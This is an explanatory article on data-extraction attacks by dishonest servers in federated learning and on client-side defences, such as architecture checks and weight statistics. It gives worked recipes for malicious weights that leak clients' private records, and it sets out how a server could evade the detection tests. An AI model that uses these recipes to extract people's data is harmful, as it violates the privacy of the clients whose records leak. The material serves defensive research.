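# Defences against malicious weight initialization in federated learning

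## How a server's choice of weights exposes clients' data

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions that hold them, which is its main appeal. A central server sends a copy of the model to clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains its copy on its own records, such as photographs, messages or patient files, and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. These changes depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside it, which the server supplies. A dishonest server can choose weights that make the returned changes contain exact copies of the clients' data. When it does so at the start of training, the attack is called malicious weight initialization, but the same manipulation also works later, on a partly trained model. Defences range from simple inspections by the client to cryptographic proofs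 and special hardware.

### A round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard federated learning protocol. The server sets the initial weights, w₀, and training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current weights to a random fraction of the clients, collects their updates and combines these into new weights.

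In the simplest version, federated stochastic gradient descent or FedSGD, the update is a single gradient. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which the model's error on the client's data (the loss) would change if that weight rose slightly. The server averages the gradients, counts clients with more data more heavily, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

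wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient from client k, nₖ the number of its examples, n the total over all clients, and η the step size. In federated averaging (FedAvg), each client takes many such steps on small batches of its own data, then returns the changed weights for the server to average. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

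Averaging models only works if they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged each pair. Two models with different random starting weights averaged to a bad model, while two with the same starting weights averaged to one better than either original. Clients therefore need a common set of starting weights, which the server supplies by default. The researchers acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required".

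*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on random masks that cancel when the server adds the masked updates together, so the server learns only their sum.

### Why a gradient can contain the data

The leak arises in an ordinary fully connected, or linear, layer. Each neuron multiplies the input features x by its weights w, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the total z = w·x + b through ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

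Suppose an example x activates the neuron by making z positive, and let δ be the rate at which the loss L changes with z. Raising the bias raises z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is ∂L/∂b = δ. Raising one weight raises z by that amount times the matching feature of x, so the weight gradient is ∂L/∂w = δx. The client sends both gradients, and the server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the client's private input x exactly. The server does not need to know δ, because it cancels, but δ must be nonzero. If z is negative, ReLU still outputs zero after any small change to the weights, so both gradients are zero and this neuron reveals nothing about the example.

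Clients normally compute gradients over a batch of B examples, and then every example that activates the neuron contributes:

∂L/∂w = (1/B) Σⱼ δⱼxⱼ  and  ∂L/∂b = (1/B) Σⱼ δⱼ

If only one example in a batch activates a neuron, dividing the gradient of the neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias returns that example exactly, because each gradient is a sum with one nonzero term. If several examples activate the neuron, the division returns a blend of them.

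Suppose a client's batch contains two examples, x₁ = (0.2, 0.8) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.4), and the server gives a neuron weights of (−1, 1) and zero bias. The neuron's totals are 0.6 for x₁ and −0.2 for x₂, so only x₁ activates it. Let δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's total, be 0.5 for x₁. The client averages over the two examples and returns a weight gradient of ½ × 0.5 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.05, 0.20) and a bias gradient of ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (0.2, 0.8), which is x₁.

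Neuron B has weights (1, 1), and both examples give a total of 1.0. Let δ be 0.6 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. The weight gradient is ½ × [0.6 × (0.2, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.4)] = (0.12, 0.28), and the bias gradient is ½ × 0.8 = 0.40. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (0.3, 0.7), a mix of three parts x₁ to one part x₂ that matches neither example. The shares always add up to one, but they can be negative. If δ for x₂ were −0.3, the result would be (−0.2, 1.2), and a feature scaled from 0 to 1 can take neither value.

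Suppose the server changes the weights of neuron B from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The totals become −0.6 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, so only x₂ activates the neuron, and division returns (0.6, 0.4). The server now has both records, although the client's data and training procedure have not changed.

A server can also exploit blends. The shares in a blend sum to one, and Bouros and Liavas (2026) use this in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* to improve a different kind of attack, in which the server searches for dummy inputs whose gradients match the ones it received.

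### Trap weights, and the leak without them

*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic et al., 2021) introduces trap weights, which make each neuron in the first fully connected layer activate for only a few inputs. For each neuron, the server fills a randomly chosen half of the weights with negative random numbers. It fills the other half with the absolute values of those numbers, multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1. Since the features lie between 0 and 1, the negative half outweighs the positive half for most inputs, and the neuron outputs zero. It activates only for an unusual example whose large features coincide with positive weights. Every neuron gets its own random arrangement, so different neurons tend to isolate different examples.

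The server has to choose the factor s carefully. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the server recovered 45.7% of the examples with s = 0.99. With s = 0.98, only 4.3% of the neurons were active, and it recovered 4.9%. With s = 0.995, nearly every neuron was active, but for several examples at once, and it recovered 5.5%. The server needs some data resembling the clients' to find the right value, though Boenisch and colleagues showed that it can also use a public dataset of the same dimensions or images that leaked in an earlier round.

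The main test used batches of 100 examples and a layer of 1,000 neurons. An example counted as recovered only if its copy had zero error. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Dataset | Recovered with honest random weights | Recovered with trap weights | Factor s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.1% | 54.0% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.9% | 54.0% | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | 21.8% | 45.7% | 0.99 |

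The comparison is a little uneven. The random-weight figures are the best results from seven ordinary initialization methods, all in a network that starts with a fully connected layer. For the two photographic datasets, the trap-weight figures come from convolutional networks whose early layers the server had set to pass the image through unchanged. Trap weights still almost certainly expose more data than random ones, and the result was similar for film reviews, where recovery rose from about 25% to 65%.

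The column for honest weights shows that data leaks even when the server does not cheat. Among 1,000 random neurons, some respond by accident to just one example in a batch of 100, and that example leaks in full. The leak also persisted through honest training. Over 30 passes through the training data, the recoverable share of an MNIST batch rose from 5.0% to 16.8%, while on CIFAR-10 it dipped before ending slightly higher than it began. Trap weights multiply the leak by about nine on MNIST but only double it on photographs. A guarantee that the server chose its weights honestly would prevent this increase, but not the leakage that occurs with honest weights.

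The server recovers a smaller share of the data when batches are larger. With 1,000 neurons, recovery on ImageNet fell from 59.5% in batches of 20 to 28.8% in batches of 200. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches, as would happen under secure aggregation, the recovered share dropped from 54% to 2%. Local training under FedAvg protected data less reliably. In a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, with five batches of ten examples per client, the server recovered 58.4% after one local pass over the data and 62% after five. In convolutional networks, the recovered copies deteriorated because local training disturbed the layers meant to pass the image through. On ImageNet, the error was negligible after one pass and very large after two.

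### How the attacks have developed

The numbers in the table are now out of date. There was a limit to how many examples trap weights could isolate. The inputs that give a neuron a total of zero form a flat boundary, so to isolate an example the server must separate it from all the others with one flat boundary. This is possible only for the outermost points of the batch. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) proved for several kinds of random data that, with the number of features fixed, the share of examples recoverable in this way shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. The limit is strictest for data with few features, such as clinical or financial tables.

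In one attack, the server keeps a neuron's weights fixed and changes only its bias from one round to the next, which moves the neuron's boundary across the data. Each time the boundary passes one more example, the difference between successive gradients exposes that example. The client returns one gradient over its full dataset in each round, and given enough rounds, the server recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples perfectly. A follow-up paper, *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), added an algebraic test that the server can use to detect when a strip between two boundaries contains exactly one record. The test matters most for tabular data, because people can't distinguish a true row from a false one by eye.

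*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that gets past the ceiling in a single round by subtracting the contributions of examples already recovered. In the example above, with the original weights, the server recovers x₁ from neuron A. The server has its own copy of the model, so it can calculate x₁'s contribution to neuron B's gradients, which is (0.06, 0.24) for the weights and 0.30 for the bias. Subtracting these leaves (0.06, 0.04) and 0.10, and dividing the first by the second gives (0.6, 0.4), which is x₂. In a real batch, each recovered example may allow the server to recover others. The calculation requires the example's label, which the server finds by trying every possible label and keeping the one that fits the gradient. A false candidate fits under no label, so this step also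 confirms that the recovered example is genuine.

A server that followed the protocol, using a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons and ordinary random weights, recovered 99.7% of ImageNet batches of 64 and 94.7% of batches of 128. That is far more than trap weights achieved in 2021 with active cheating. But recovery fell to 17.5% at a batch size of 256, and on MNIST it was 48.4% for batches of 64 and under 2% for batches of 128. A server that manipulates the weights can do better by setting the biases so that some neurons respond to one example, others to two or three, and a few to many, in proportions taken from the theory of error-correcting codes. This recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many of the datasets. These attacks assume FedSGD and a fully connected first layer, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work.

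Convolutional networks were also an obstacle for trap weights. An image can pass unchanged through the early layers only if none of its input values are negative, because ReLU sets negative values to zero, and common preprocessing centres the data on zero, which makes some values negative. The attack in *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not need the image to pass through unchanged. The server recovers the intermediate values that enter an existing fully connected layer deeper in the network, then searches for the simplest input that could have produced them, meaning the one with the fewest non-zero numbers when written in a suitable form. Most natural images, sounds and texts need only a few non-zero numbers in such a form. The method needs no change to the architecture, and Gong and colleagues tested it on images, text and audio.

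Similar attacks also work on large pretrained models. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), clients keep a pretrained model frozen and train only small added modules, which keeps their updates short. The frozen weights still affect the modules' gradients, and *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a server can poison these weights, together with the modules' starting values, to recover private text and images from those gradients.

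### What the server can do and what the client can know

In this literature, a malicious server controls the weights it sends, reads the updates clients return, and usually chooses which clients take part in a round. It may manipulate the first model or replace a later one. *MAUI* (2025), a study of attacks on federated fine-tuning, assumes that the server can send arbitrary weights in any round. Boenisch and colleagues point out that a server can send trap weights to a few clients in a few rounds and the honest model to everyone else. This tactic has been known as model inconsistency since *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021). Training continues on the honest updates and still produces a good model, so clients cannot rely on poor final performance to reveal the attack.

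The attacker could be someone other than the organisation that runs the server. Boenisch and colleagues mention rogue employees, and Gong and colleagues note that anyone who obtains the server's state through a temporary breach could mount the same attack. An honest operator may therefore also want these defences in case its own infrastructure is compromised.

The client is in a weaker position than the server but has some means of defending itself. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a client knows the architecture, has its own data, can examine the model it receives and its own update before sending anything, and keeps the model it trained the last time it took part. The client does not ordinarily see other clients' models or updates, or the server's computations.

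How much a client can find by examining the weights depends on how the server made them. Carletti and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In handcrafted manipulation, the attacker uses the mathematics of the gradient to work out which weights would leak data, and sets them by explicit rules. This approach includes trap weights, early attacks that inserted whole layers, and an attack that sets most of the final layer's weights to zero so that one example dominates the gradient. In learned manipulation, the attacker trains the model for extraction, typically on data similar to the clients'. SEER, for example, trains the shared model jointly with a secret decoder. Handcrafted weights tend to have regularities that a client can look for, while learned weights come from the same kind of process as an honest server's and lack such obvious signs.

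Some researchers doubt that any of this is a serious threat in practice. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that an attack cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect, and that FedAvg and modern normalization layers (components that rescale values inside the network) greatly weaken learned attacks. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, judge attacks by malicious servers effective but impractical, because clients can detect them easily. But clients can only detect an attack if they check what they receive. The attack papers generally assume that they do not, and Diana and colleagues state that clients apply the received parameters without verification. Guo and colleagues recommend that clients check both the architecture and the parameters on receipt. Such checks do not prevent the leak from honest weights, because those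 weights have not been manipulated.

A client can check whether the architecture is the agreed one, and then whether the weights look normal and behave normally on its own data. Learned manipulation makes these checks less reliable, so the client has reason to check instead whether the server drew the initial weights at random and computed the later ones from the clients' updates. A client cannot tell on its own whether everyone received the same weights, so the protocol has to provide a way to check. Even weights that have not been manipulated leak data through the updates, so a client that has made all these checks still needs to know how much an update can reveal.

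## Checking the model's architecture

A client can first check whether the server has sent the model that the participants agreed to train. Some attacks fail this check because they add layers. Data leak most easily from a large linear layer that receives the raw input. Ordinary image-recognition networks have no such layer, so the attacker inserts one.

### Attacks that insert layers

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) introduced the imprint module, a layer that the server inserts into the model. Its neurons all have the same weights, so they all measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness. Their biases differ, so each neuron activates only for images above its own brightness cut-off. If exactly one image in the batch falls between two neighbouring cut-offs, it activates only the neuron with the lower cut-off, while every brighter image activates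 both. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's cancels the brighter images' contributions and leaves that of the image in between. The cancellation is exact only if the next layer applies the same weights to every imprint neuron's output, so the server sets them that way.

Suppose a batch contains two records, p = (0.2, 0.4) and q = (0.6, 0.8), with averages of 0.3 and 0.7. Two neurons have weights of (½, ½) and cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, so both records activate the first neuron and only q activates the second. The loss changes at a rate of 0.4 with respect to either neuron's output for p and 0.2 for q. Averaged over the batch, the first neuron's gradients are (0.10, 0.16) for the weights and 0.30 for the bias, and the second neuron's are (0.06, 0.08) and 0.10. Dividing the second neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives q. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients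 from the first's leaves (0.04, 0.08) and 0.20, and the same division gives p.

The server has to know roughly how brightness varies among the clients' images, but Fowl and colleagues could estimate this closely from 0.1% of ImageNet. They put a 128-neuron module in front of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, and recovered 66% of a batch of 64 photographs closely enough to match each copy to its original. A better choice of measurement raised this to 80%. Boenisch and colleagues compared the module with their own trap weights and found that it needed about 150 neurons on ImageNet and 400 on MNIST to recover as much as trap weights did with 1,000.

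The inserted layer has to be large because one neuron's weight gradient can hold only one copy of the layer's input. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *LOKI* that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the layer needs at least 3,072 weights for every image the server hopes to recover. In practice attackers use about four neurons per image, because several images often fall between the same cut-offs. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, 128 neurons need 19 million weights, more than all of ResNet-18. The layer also has to be near the input, because deeper layers receive processed features unless the server makes the earlier layers pass the image through.

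A server can recover one example at a time with only two neurons. Fowl and colleagues used this version to recover a single photograph from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs. The two neurons add about 300,000 weights, a few per cent of the number in ResNet-18.

Secure aggregation makes the attack harder, because images from all clients then fall between the same cut-offs. A larger layer compensates for this under FedSGD but not under FedAvg. Closer cut-offs require larger weights in the FedAvg version of the module, and clients' small changes to these weights get lost in rounding. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of images recovered fell to 7.6% with 15 clients and below 1% with 30.

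Their own attack, LOKI, keeps the clients' data separate when secure aggregation adds the updates together. It inserts a convolutional layer followed by two linear layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and each kernel produces one output channel. Three kernels are enough to copy a colour image, one for each colour. For 100 clients, the layer has 300 kernels, and the server sends each client a version in which a different set of three kernels copies the image and the other 297 output zero. The first client's images then affect only the linear-layer weights attached to channels 1 to 3, the second client's only those attached to channels 4 to 6, and so on. Because each client affects separate weights, the server also learns whose image it has recovered.

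With 100 clients holding 64 images each, LOKI recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images after one round of FedAvg. The imprint module, aimed at one client through model inconsistency, recovered 50. LOKI's module had about 80 million parameters, roughly three times as many as the network it was added to. The server can also send every client the same version of LOKI's module, which recovers slightly less and needs to be about twice as large. Checking the architecture would catch this version, but checking that all clients received the same model would not.

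### Comparing the model with a specification

Carletti and colleagues consider inserted layers easy to detect, because participants agree on the architecture beforehand and the added layers produce unexpected parameter counts and layer patterns. To check for them, the client needs a specification obtained separately from the weights. It should list every layer's name, type, position and weight shape, along with operations that have no weights, such as activation functions and pooling (which shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values). The client compares the received model with this list and declines to train if anything differs. The comparison has to cover the whole network, because an imprint module can sit deep inside it, and it has to be exact, because a two-neuron module could pass a check that tolerates differences of a few per cent.

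The table shows a small example image classifier from *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), with a 128-neuron imprint module added at the front.

| Layer | Shape of weights | Parameters, including biases | In the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| inserted 1 | 128 × 3,072 | 393,344 | no |
| inserted 2 | 3,072 × 128 | 396,288 | no |
| conv1 | 6 × 3 × 5 × 5 | 456 | yes |
| conv2 | 16 × 6 × 5 × 5 | 2,416 | yes |
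| fc1 | 120 × 400 | 48,120 | yes |
| fc2 | 84 × 120 | 10,164 | yes |
| fc3 | 10 × 84 | 850 | yes |

The agreed network has 62,006 parameters, and the received one has 851,638.

Common software does much of this comparison automatically. PyTorch, a neural network library, stores weights in a `state_dict`, a table that maps each name to an array of numbers. The client builds the network from its own code, then calls `load_state_dict` to copy the received arrays into it. According to PyTorch's source code, loading is strict by default. The function raises an error if the received table contains a name that the client's network lacks, omits one that it has, or holds an array of the wrong shape. It raises the error only after copying all the arrays that match, so a client program that catches the error and continues will train with the server's values in the matching layers.

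With strictness off, the function ignores unknown names, leaves any layer missing from the file at its current values, and returns lists of the unknown and missing names. Arrays of the wrong shape still cause an error. Developers have legitimate reasons to turn strictness off, such as starting training from an older model that only partly matches. An inserted layer has no effect in either mode because the function cannot add layers to the client's network, but with strictness off, the client detects the attempt only if it checks the returned lists.

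Wang and Li conclude that inserted layers fail even against clients that take no precautions. This holds for clients that build the network from their own code, but Fowl and colleagues assume that the server supplies the architecture as well as the weights. PyTorch allows this through its TorchScript format. According to Palo Alto Networks, a TorchScript file contains the source code of the model's computation together with the weights. A client that loads the file runs whatever layers are in it. Strict loading doesn't help here, because the network and the weights come from the same sender and always match. The client could check the received code against its own specification, but it would have to examine every operation and connection, and building the network from the specification would be simpler.

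PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* warns that models are programs and recommends distributing code and weights separately. Loading a file of weights can also be dangerous. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory during loading, even in the mode meant to accept only weights. This could happen before any names were compared.

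A matching `state_dict` does not prove that the architecture matches. It lists only layers with learned weights or stored statistics, so the ReLU functions and pooling in Inkawhich's classifier do not appear. A server that supplied the code could replace ReLU with a function that is flat below 0 and above 1 without changing any name or shape in the `state_dict`. The imprint module uses such a function against FedAvg.

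### What a matching architecture still allows

Carletti and colleagues list eight attacks by malicious servers, of which only the imprint module and LOKI change the architecture. The other six, including trap weights, change only the values of the weights, which strict loading accepts as long as the arrays have the right shape. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues designed one of the six, SEER, to work on standard networks (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2023).

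The server doesn't need to insert an imprint module if the agreed network already has a suitable linear layer near the input, as many models for tabular data do. In a convolutional network, the server can use the linear layers near the end if the earlier layers pass the image through. Garov and colleagues argue that this cannot work well in realistic networks, because pooling and strides (steps that skip pixels) discard too much of the image. But Boenisch and colleagues recovered reduced copies of ImageNet photographs from two standard types of network, and Zhao and colleagues found that the content of images was still clear after pooling. Pooling can prevent exact copies, but a blurred photograph may still reveal who or what is in it.

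A client that checks only whether the model matches the agreed architecture would still accept one that leaks data. The server's operator usually proposes the architecture, and Boenisch and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator has an incentive to propose one that leaks. A wide first layer, for example, is easy to present as an ordinary design choice. With trap weights and batches of 100, widening that layer from 200 to 3,000 neurons raised the share of images recovered from 24% to 58% on ImageNet and from 22% to 75% on MNIST. Fowl and colleagues note that even studies of supposedly honest servers often used networks that happened to favour the attacker, such as very wide networks or those with special activation functions.

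### Choosing an architecture that leaks less

Clients who can influence the model's specification can ask for a narrower first linear layer, or for no linear layer near the input. This reduces how much training data the gradient can contain, whether or not the server manipulates the weights.

Boenisch and colleagues also suggest replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number, such as 0.1, instead of setting them to zero. Every example then contributes to every neuron's gradient, so trap weights can no longer isolate a single example. Sigmoid and tanh, two other common activation functions, offer less protection because they have flat regions that an attacker can use in the same way as ReLU's.

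Leaky ReLU does not stop the imprint module, because the subtraction also removes the extra contributions. In the example with two records, p now adds a tenth of its usual contribution to the second neuron, whose gradients become (0.064, 0.088) and 0.12. Dividing these gives a blend of p and q, but subtracting them from the first neuron's gradients leaves (0.036, 0.072) and 0.18, and dividing these still gives p exactly. The server can recover q by adding just a third neuron with a cut-off above both records and subtracting its gradients from the second neuron's.

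Pooling and dropout (which sets random values to zero during training) make the recovered data less faithful if they come before the linear layer. They give little protection if the server designs the network, because it can instead shrink images with convolutional layers, which can preserve all the information if they have enough parameters.

Boenisch and colleagues judge pooling and dropout by how much they degrade the recovered data, but not by how much they reduce the model's accuracy. That reduction probably depends on the type of data. Standard image classifiers already use pooling and keep their linear layers near the end, so a rule against early linear layers would affect them little. Models for clinical or financial tables often start with a linear layer, and narrowing it limits the patterns they can learn. Heavy pooling can remove small details that matter in a medical scan. A fixed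 specification also makes training less flexible, because every change to the architecture requires a new agreement. Some methods for training on phones send different architectures to different devices, and each architecture would need its own specification.

### Who writes the client software

These checks run in the client's software, so they are not independent of the server's operator when the operator writes that software, as is often the case. A dishonest operator could leave the checks out, or simply program the app to upload the data. Boenisch and colleagues raise the same problem about batch sizes, because users can insist on large batches only if they control how training runs on their device.

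Checking the architecture in the app still has some value when one company writes both the app and the server software. A new version of the app usually goes to all users and leaves a copy on their devices that outsiders can examine, whereas the server can send different weights in every round and to each client. A rogue employee or intruder who controls the server but not the app's release can send a manipulated model but cannot remove the check. The app's software and the model can also come from different organisations. Fowl and colleagues describe services that let outside organisations train their own models through an established federated learning protocol. The service's developers could require every model to match an approved architecture.

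If the client is open source, outsiders can confirm that it builds the network from its own definition and loads weights strictly. But users normally install a compiled app, which may differ from the published code. Reproducible builds make such differences detectable, because anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file as the developer and can compare it with the one users receive. Neither measure helps much if the app downloads model code from the server while running, or if an automatic update installs a new version before anyone has examined it.

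Hospitals and banks can check a model's architecture more easily than phone owners can. A group of ten hospitals can negotiate a specification, and each can write or review the code that builds the model and run it on its own machines. A hospital that installs the coordinator's software without reviewing it gives up this advantage. A phone can compare names and shapes with almost no computation. Zhao and colleagues argue that phones lack the computing power to verify models thoroughly, which may be true of more demanding tests. The greater difficulty is that phone owners have no specification of their own and cannot easily inspect an app. Someone independent of the server's operator, such as the maker of the phone's operating system or of the federated learning software, would have to provide a specification and inspect the app for them.

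## Inspecting the weights before training

A server that keeps to the agreed architecture can still choose every weight. Before running the model on private data, the client can check the weights for signs of handcrafted manipulation that random initialization and ordinary training almost never produce.

### Filters that copy the image

To use trap weights in a convolutional network, the server makes the early layers pass the image through. It gives them kernels (filters) whose only nonzero weight is in the middle, so each output pixel copies one input pixel.

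Garov and colleagues propose a simple test for such filters. For each filter in the first convolutional layer, the client divides the largest weight by the sum of all the others, ignoring signs:

T = max |w| / (Σ |w| − max |w|)

A filter that only copies has an infinite T because its other weights are all zero. At T = 1, one pixel has as much weight as all the others together. Garov and colleagues measured T in eight snapshots from ordinary training and in four networks they trained for SEER. Every value was below 0.3, so a client that rejects any model with a filter above 1 should see few false alarms, although twelve versions of one network are a small sample.

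Boenisch and colleagues suggest two disguises. The server can fill the filters it doesn't need with random weights, and it can replace the 1 in each copying filter with another positive number, which it divides out after the attack. Neither disguise changes T for the copying filters. But the client has to look at every filter separately, because a colour image needs only three copying filters and the first layer in these experiments had 128.

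Adding noise disguises the filter better. A 3-by-3 filter for colour images has 27 weights. If the server sets one of them to 1 and gives the other 26 an average size of 0.05, T falls to 1/1.3, or 0.77. To get T below 0.3, the other weights must average about 0.13, and together they outweigh the copied pixel by more than three to one. Garov and colleagues argue that such noise spoils the recovered images. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and a server that knows the filters might be able to undo some of the mixing.

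The server needs fewer changes in residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers. Boenisch and colleagues set only the first convolutional layer to copy the image and let the skip connections carry it onward. They also set to zero the later filters whose output would be added to the image. The test still detects this version because it examines the first layer, but it does not detect SEER, whose learned filters look ordinary.

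### Four statistics for linear layers

Carletti and colleagues designed a broader test, their Algorithm 1, for the linear layers. The weights of a linear layer form a matrix W with a row for each of its n neurons and a column for each of its d inputs. The client computes four statistics for each layer and compares them with thresholds, for which the researchers offer three settings.

| Statistic | Formula | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
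|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron diversity | D = Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖ / (n(n − 1)) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Weight entropy | H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank ratio | R = rank(W) / min(n, d) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bias score | 1 point if sorted, 1 if evenly spaced | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The client refuses to train if D, H or R is below its threshold in any linear layer, or if the biases score at least one point.

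Neuron diversity is the average distance between the weights of two neurons, so it is zero when all neurons are identical. To compute the entropy H, the client sorts the weights into bins by size and finds the share pᵢ that lands in each bin i. H is 0 if all weights fall in one bin and 3 if they spread evenly over eight bins. The rank is the number of rows left after the client discards, one at a time, each row it could build by scaling and adding the remaining rows. Random matrices almost always have the highest possible rank, so R is 1.

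Three small matrices show how manipulation affects diversity and rank. In the first, the pairwise distances between the three rows are 1.005, 0.949 and 0.900, which average 0.95, and no row is a linear combination of the other two.

| Matrix | Rows | D | Rank | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), (−0.3, 0.4, 0.2), (0.1, 0.3, −0.6) | 0.95 | 3 | 1 |
| Identical neurons | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
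| One opposite pair | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), (−0.5, 0.2, −0.1), (0.1, 0.3, −0.6) | 0.94 | 2 | 0.67 |

The matrix with identical neurons fails both tests. In the last matrix, the second row is the first multiplied by −1. This matrix has almost the same diversity as the ordinary one, so only the rank ratio reveals the manipulation.

### Why Scale-MIA and paired weights fail the tests

Carletti and colleagues chose these statistics with two attacks in mind that leave the architecture unchanged and were considered hard to detect. One is Scale-MIA, published by Shi and colleagues in 2025, which applies the idea of the imprint module to linear layers already present near the end of the network. As in that module, the neurons in one layer differ only in their cut-offs, and the weights of the next layer are uniform. The server uses the gradients to recover the features that entered the first of these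 layers, then turns them back into images with a decoder it has trained on similar data.

The identical neurons give the first layer a diversity of zero and a rank of 1. The next layer also has zero diversity and a rank of 1, and its entropy is zero because all its weights are equal. The server cannot vary these weights without weakening the attack, because the subtraction that isolates an example depends on their being equal.

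The bias score contributes less. As printed, it checks whether the biases rise from one neuron to the next, but in this attack they fall, because each bias is the negative of a cut-off. A client should test for both orders. Even then, the server can evade the test by shuffling the neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes. The test for even spacing is no more reliable. The server places the cut-offs so that an example is equally likely to fall between any two neighbours, so they are evenly spaced only if the measured quantity is uniformly distributed.

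The bias score also causes false alarms. Many honestly initialized networks start with all biases at zero, including the one in Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's experiments, and zeros are perfectly evenly spaced. An output layer with two neurons has only one gap between its biases, so their spacing is always regular, and they are in rising order half the time. A client would need exceptions for both cases.

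The paired-weight attack, which Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy published in 2024, arranges neurons in pairs. The weights and bias of one neuron are those of its partner multiplied by a negative number, so their inputs to ReLU have opposite signs and at most one of them activates. This fixed pattern of activation lets the server reconstruct the layer's input from the gradients. To recover the image from that input, the server also replaces the convolutional filters with pairs that add up the pixels in a small region, one with only positive weights and one with only negative weights. The server estimates each pixel by averaging the upper and lower bounds that these filters give.

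These filters would pass the test for copying. A filter with nine equal weights has a T of 1/8, well under 0.3. The linear layer is easier to detect, because each pair adds only one independent row. A layer with 120 neurons and 400 inputs, like the one in the small image classifier described earlier, has a rank of at most 60 and a rank ratio of at most 0.5. That fails the standard threshold of 0.8 but can pass the conservative threshold, which rejects only values below 0.5. Even then, the regular patterns the attack imposes on later layers may still reveal it.

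The rank test fails completely if a layer has many more neurons than inputs, which is common in models for tabular data. With 100 neurons and 30 inputs, 50 pairs are more than enough to reach the maximum rank of 30, so R is 1. A client could detect these pairs by comparing the directions of the neurons. The neurons in a pair point in exactly opposite directions, which almost never happens by chance. The comparison takes about as much work as computing D.

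### How easily a server could adapt

Carletti and colleagues ran both attacks with the original code and settings. Their combined tests flagged every manipulated model, but the reported rates include two tests that run the model on the client's data, so it is unclear how many models the weight tests alone would have caught. The experiments also don't show what happens when the server knows the tests' thresholds.

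Some arithmetic suggests that a server could easily meet the diversity threshold. Suppose it adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00004 to each weight in a layer of identical neurons with 512 inputs. The average distance between two neurons becomes about 0.00004 × √(2 × 512), or 0.0013, which is above the standard threshold. Ten times as much noise would exceed the aggressive threshold and still be only about 1% of the size of ordinary weights in such a layer, which are around 0.04. The noise would hardly affect the attack in the first of the two manipulated layers, because it would move an example across a cut-off only if the example was already very close to it. In the second, it would make the subtraction slightly inexact.

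The same noise technically gives the matrix full rank. A client can counter this by measuring how much the rows differ, for example by ignoring any independent direction that accounts for less than a thousandth of the matrix's total size. It can also divide D by the average length of a row, so that the threshold adjusts to the size of the layer. These changes would force the server to add more noise and accept worse copies, but nobody has established how much noise it would need or how much worse the copies would be.

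Stricter thresholds also reject more models from honest servers, especially compressed models. If a server rounds weights to eight possible values to save bandwidth, the entropy cannot exceed 3 bits, and the standard test will almost always flag the layer. Pruning, which sets most weights to zero, also lowers the entropy. In low-rank adaptation, one of the two matrices in each added module normally starts as all zeros, which fails every test in the table. The specification must therefore state which layers are compressed or start at zero, and the client must treat them differently.

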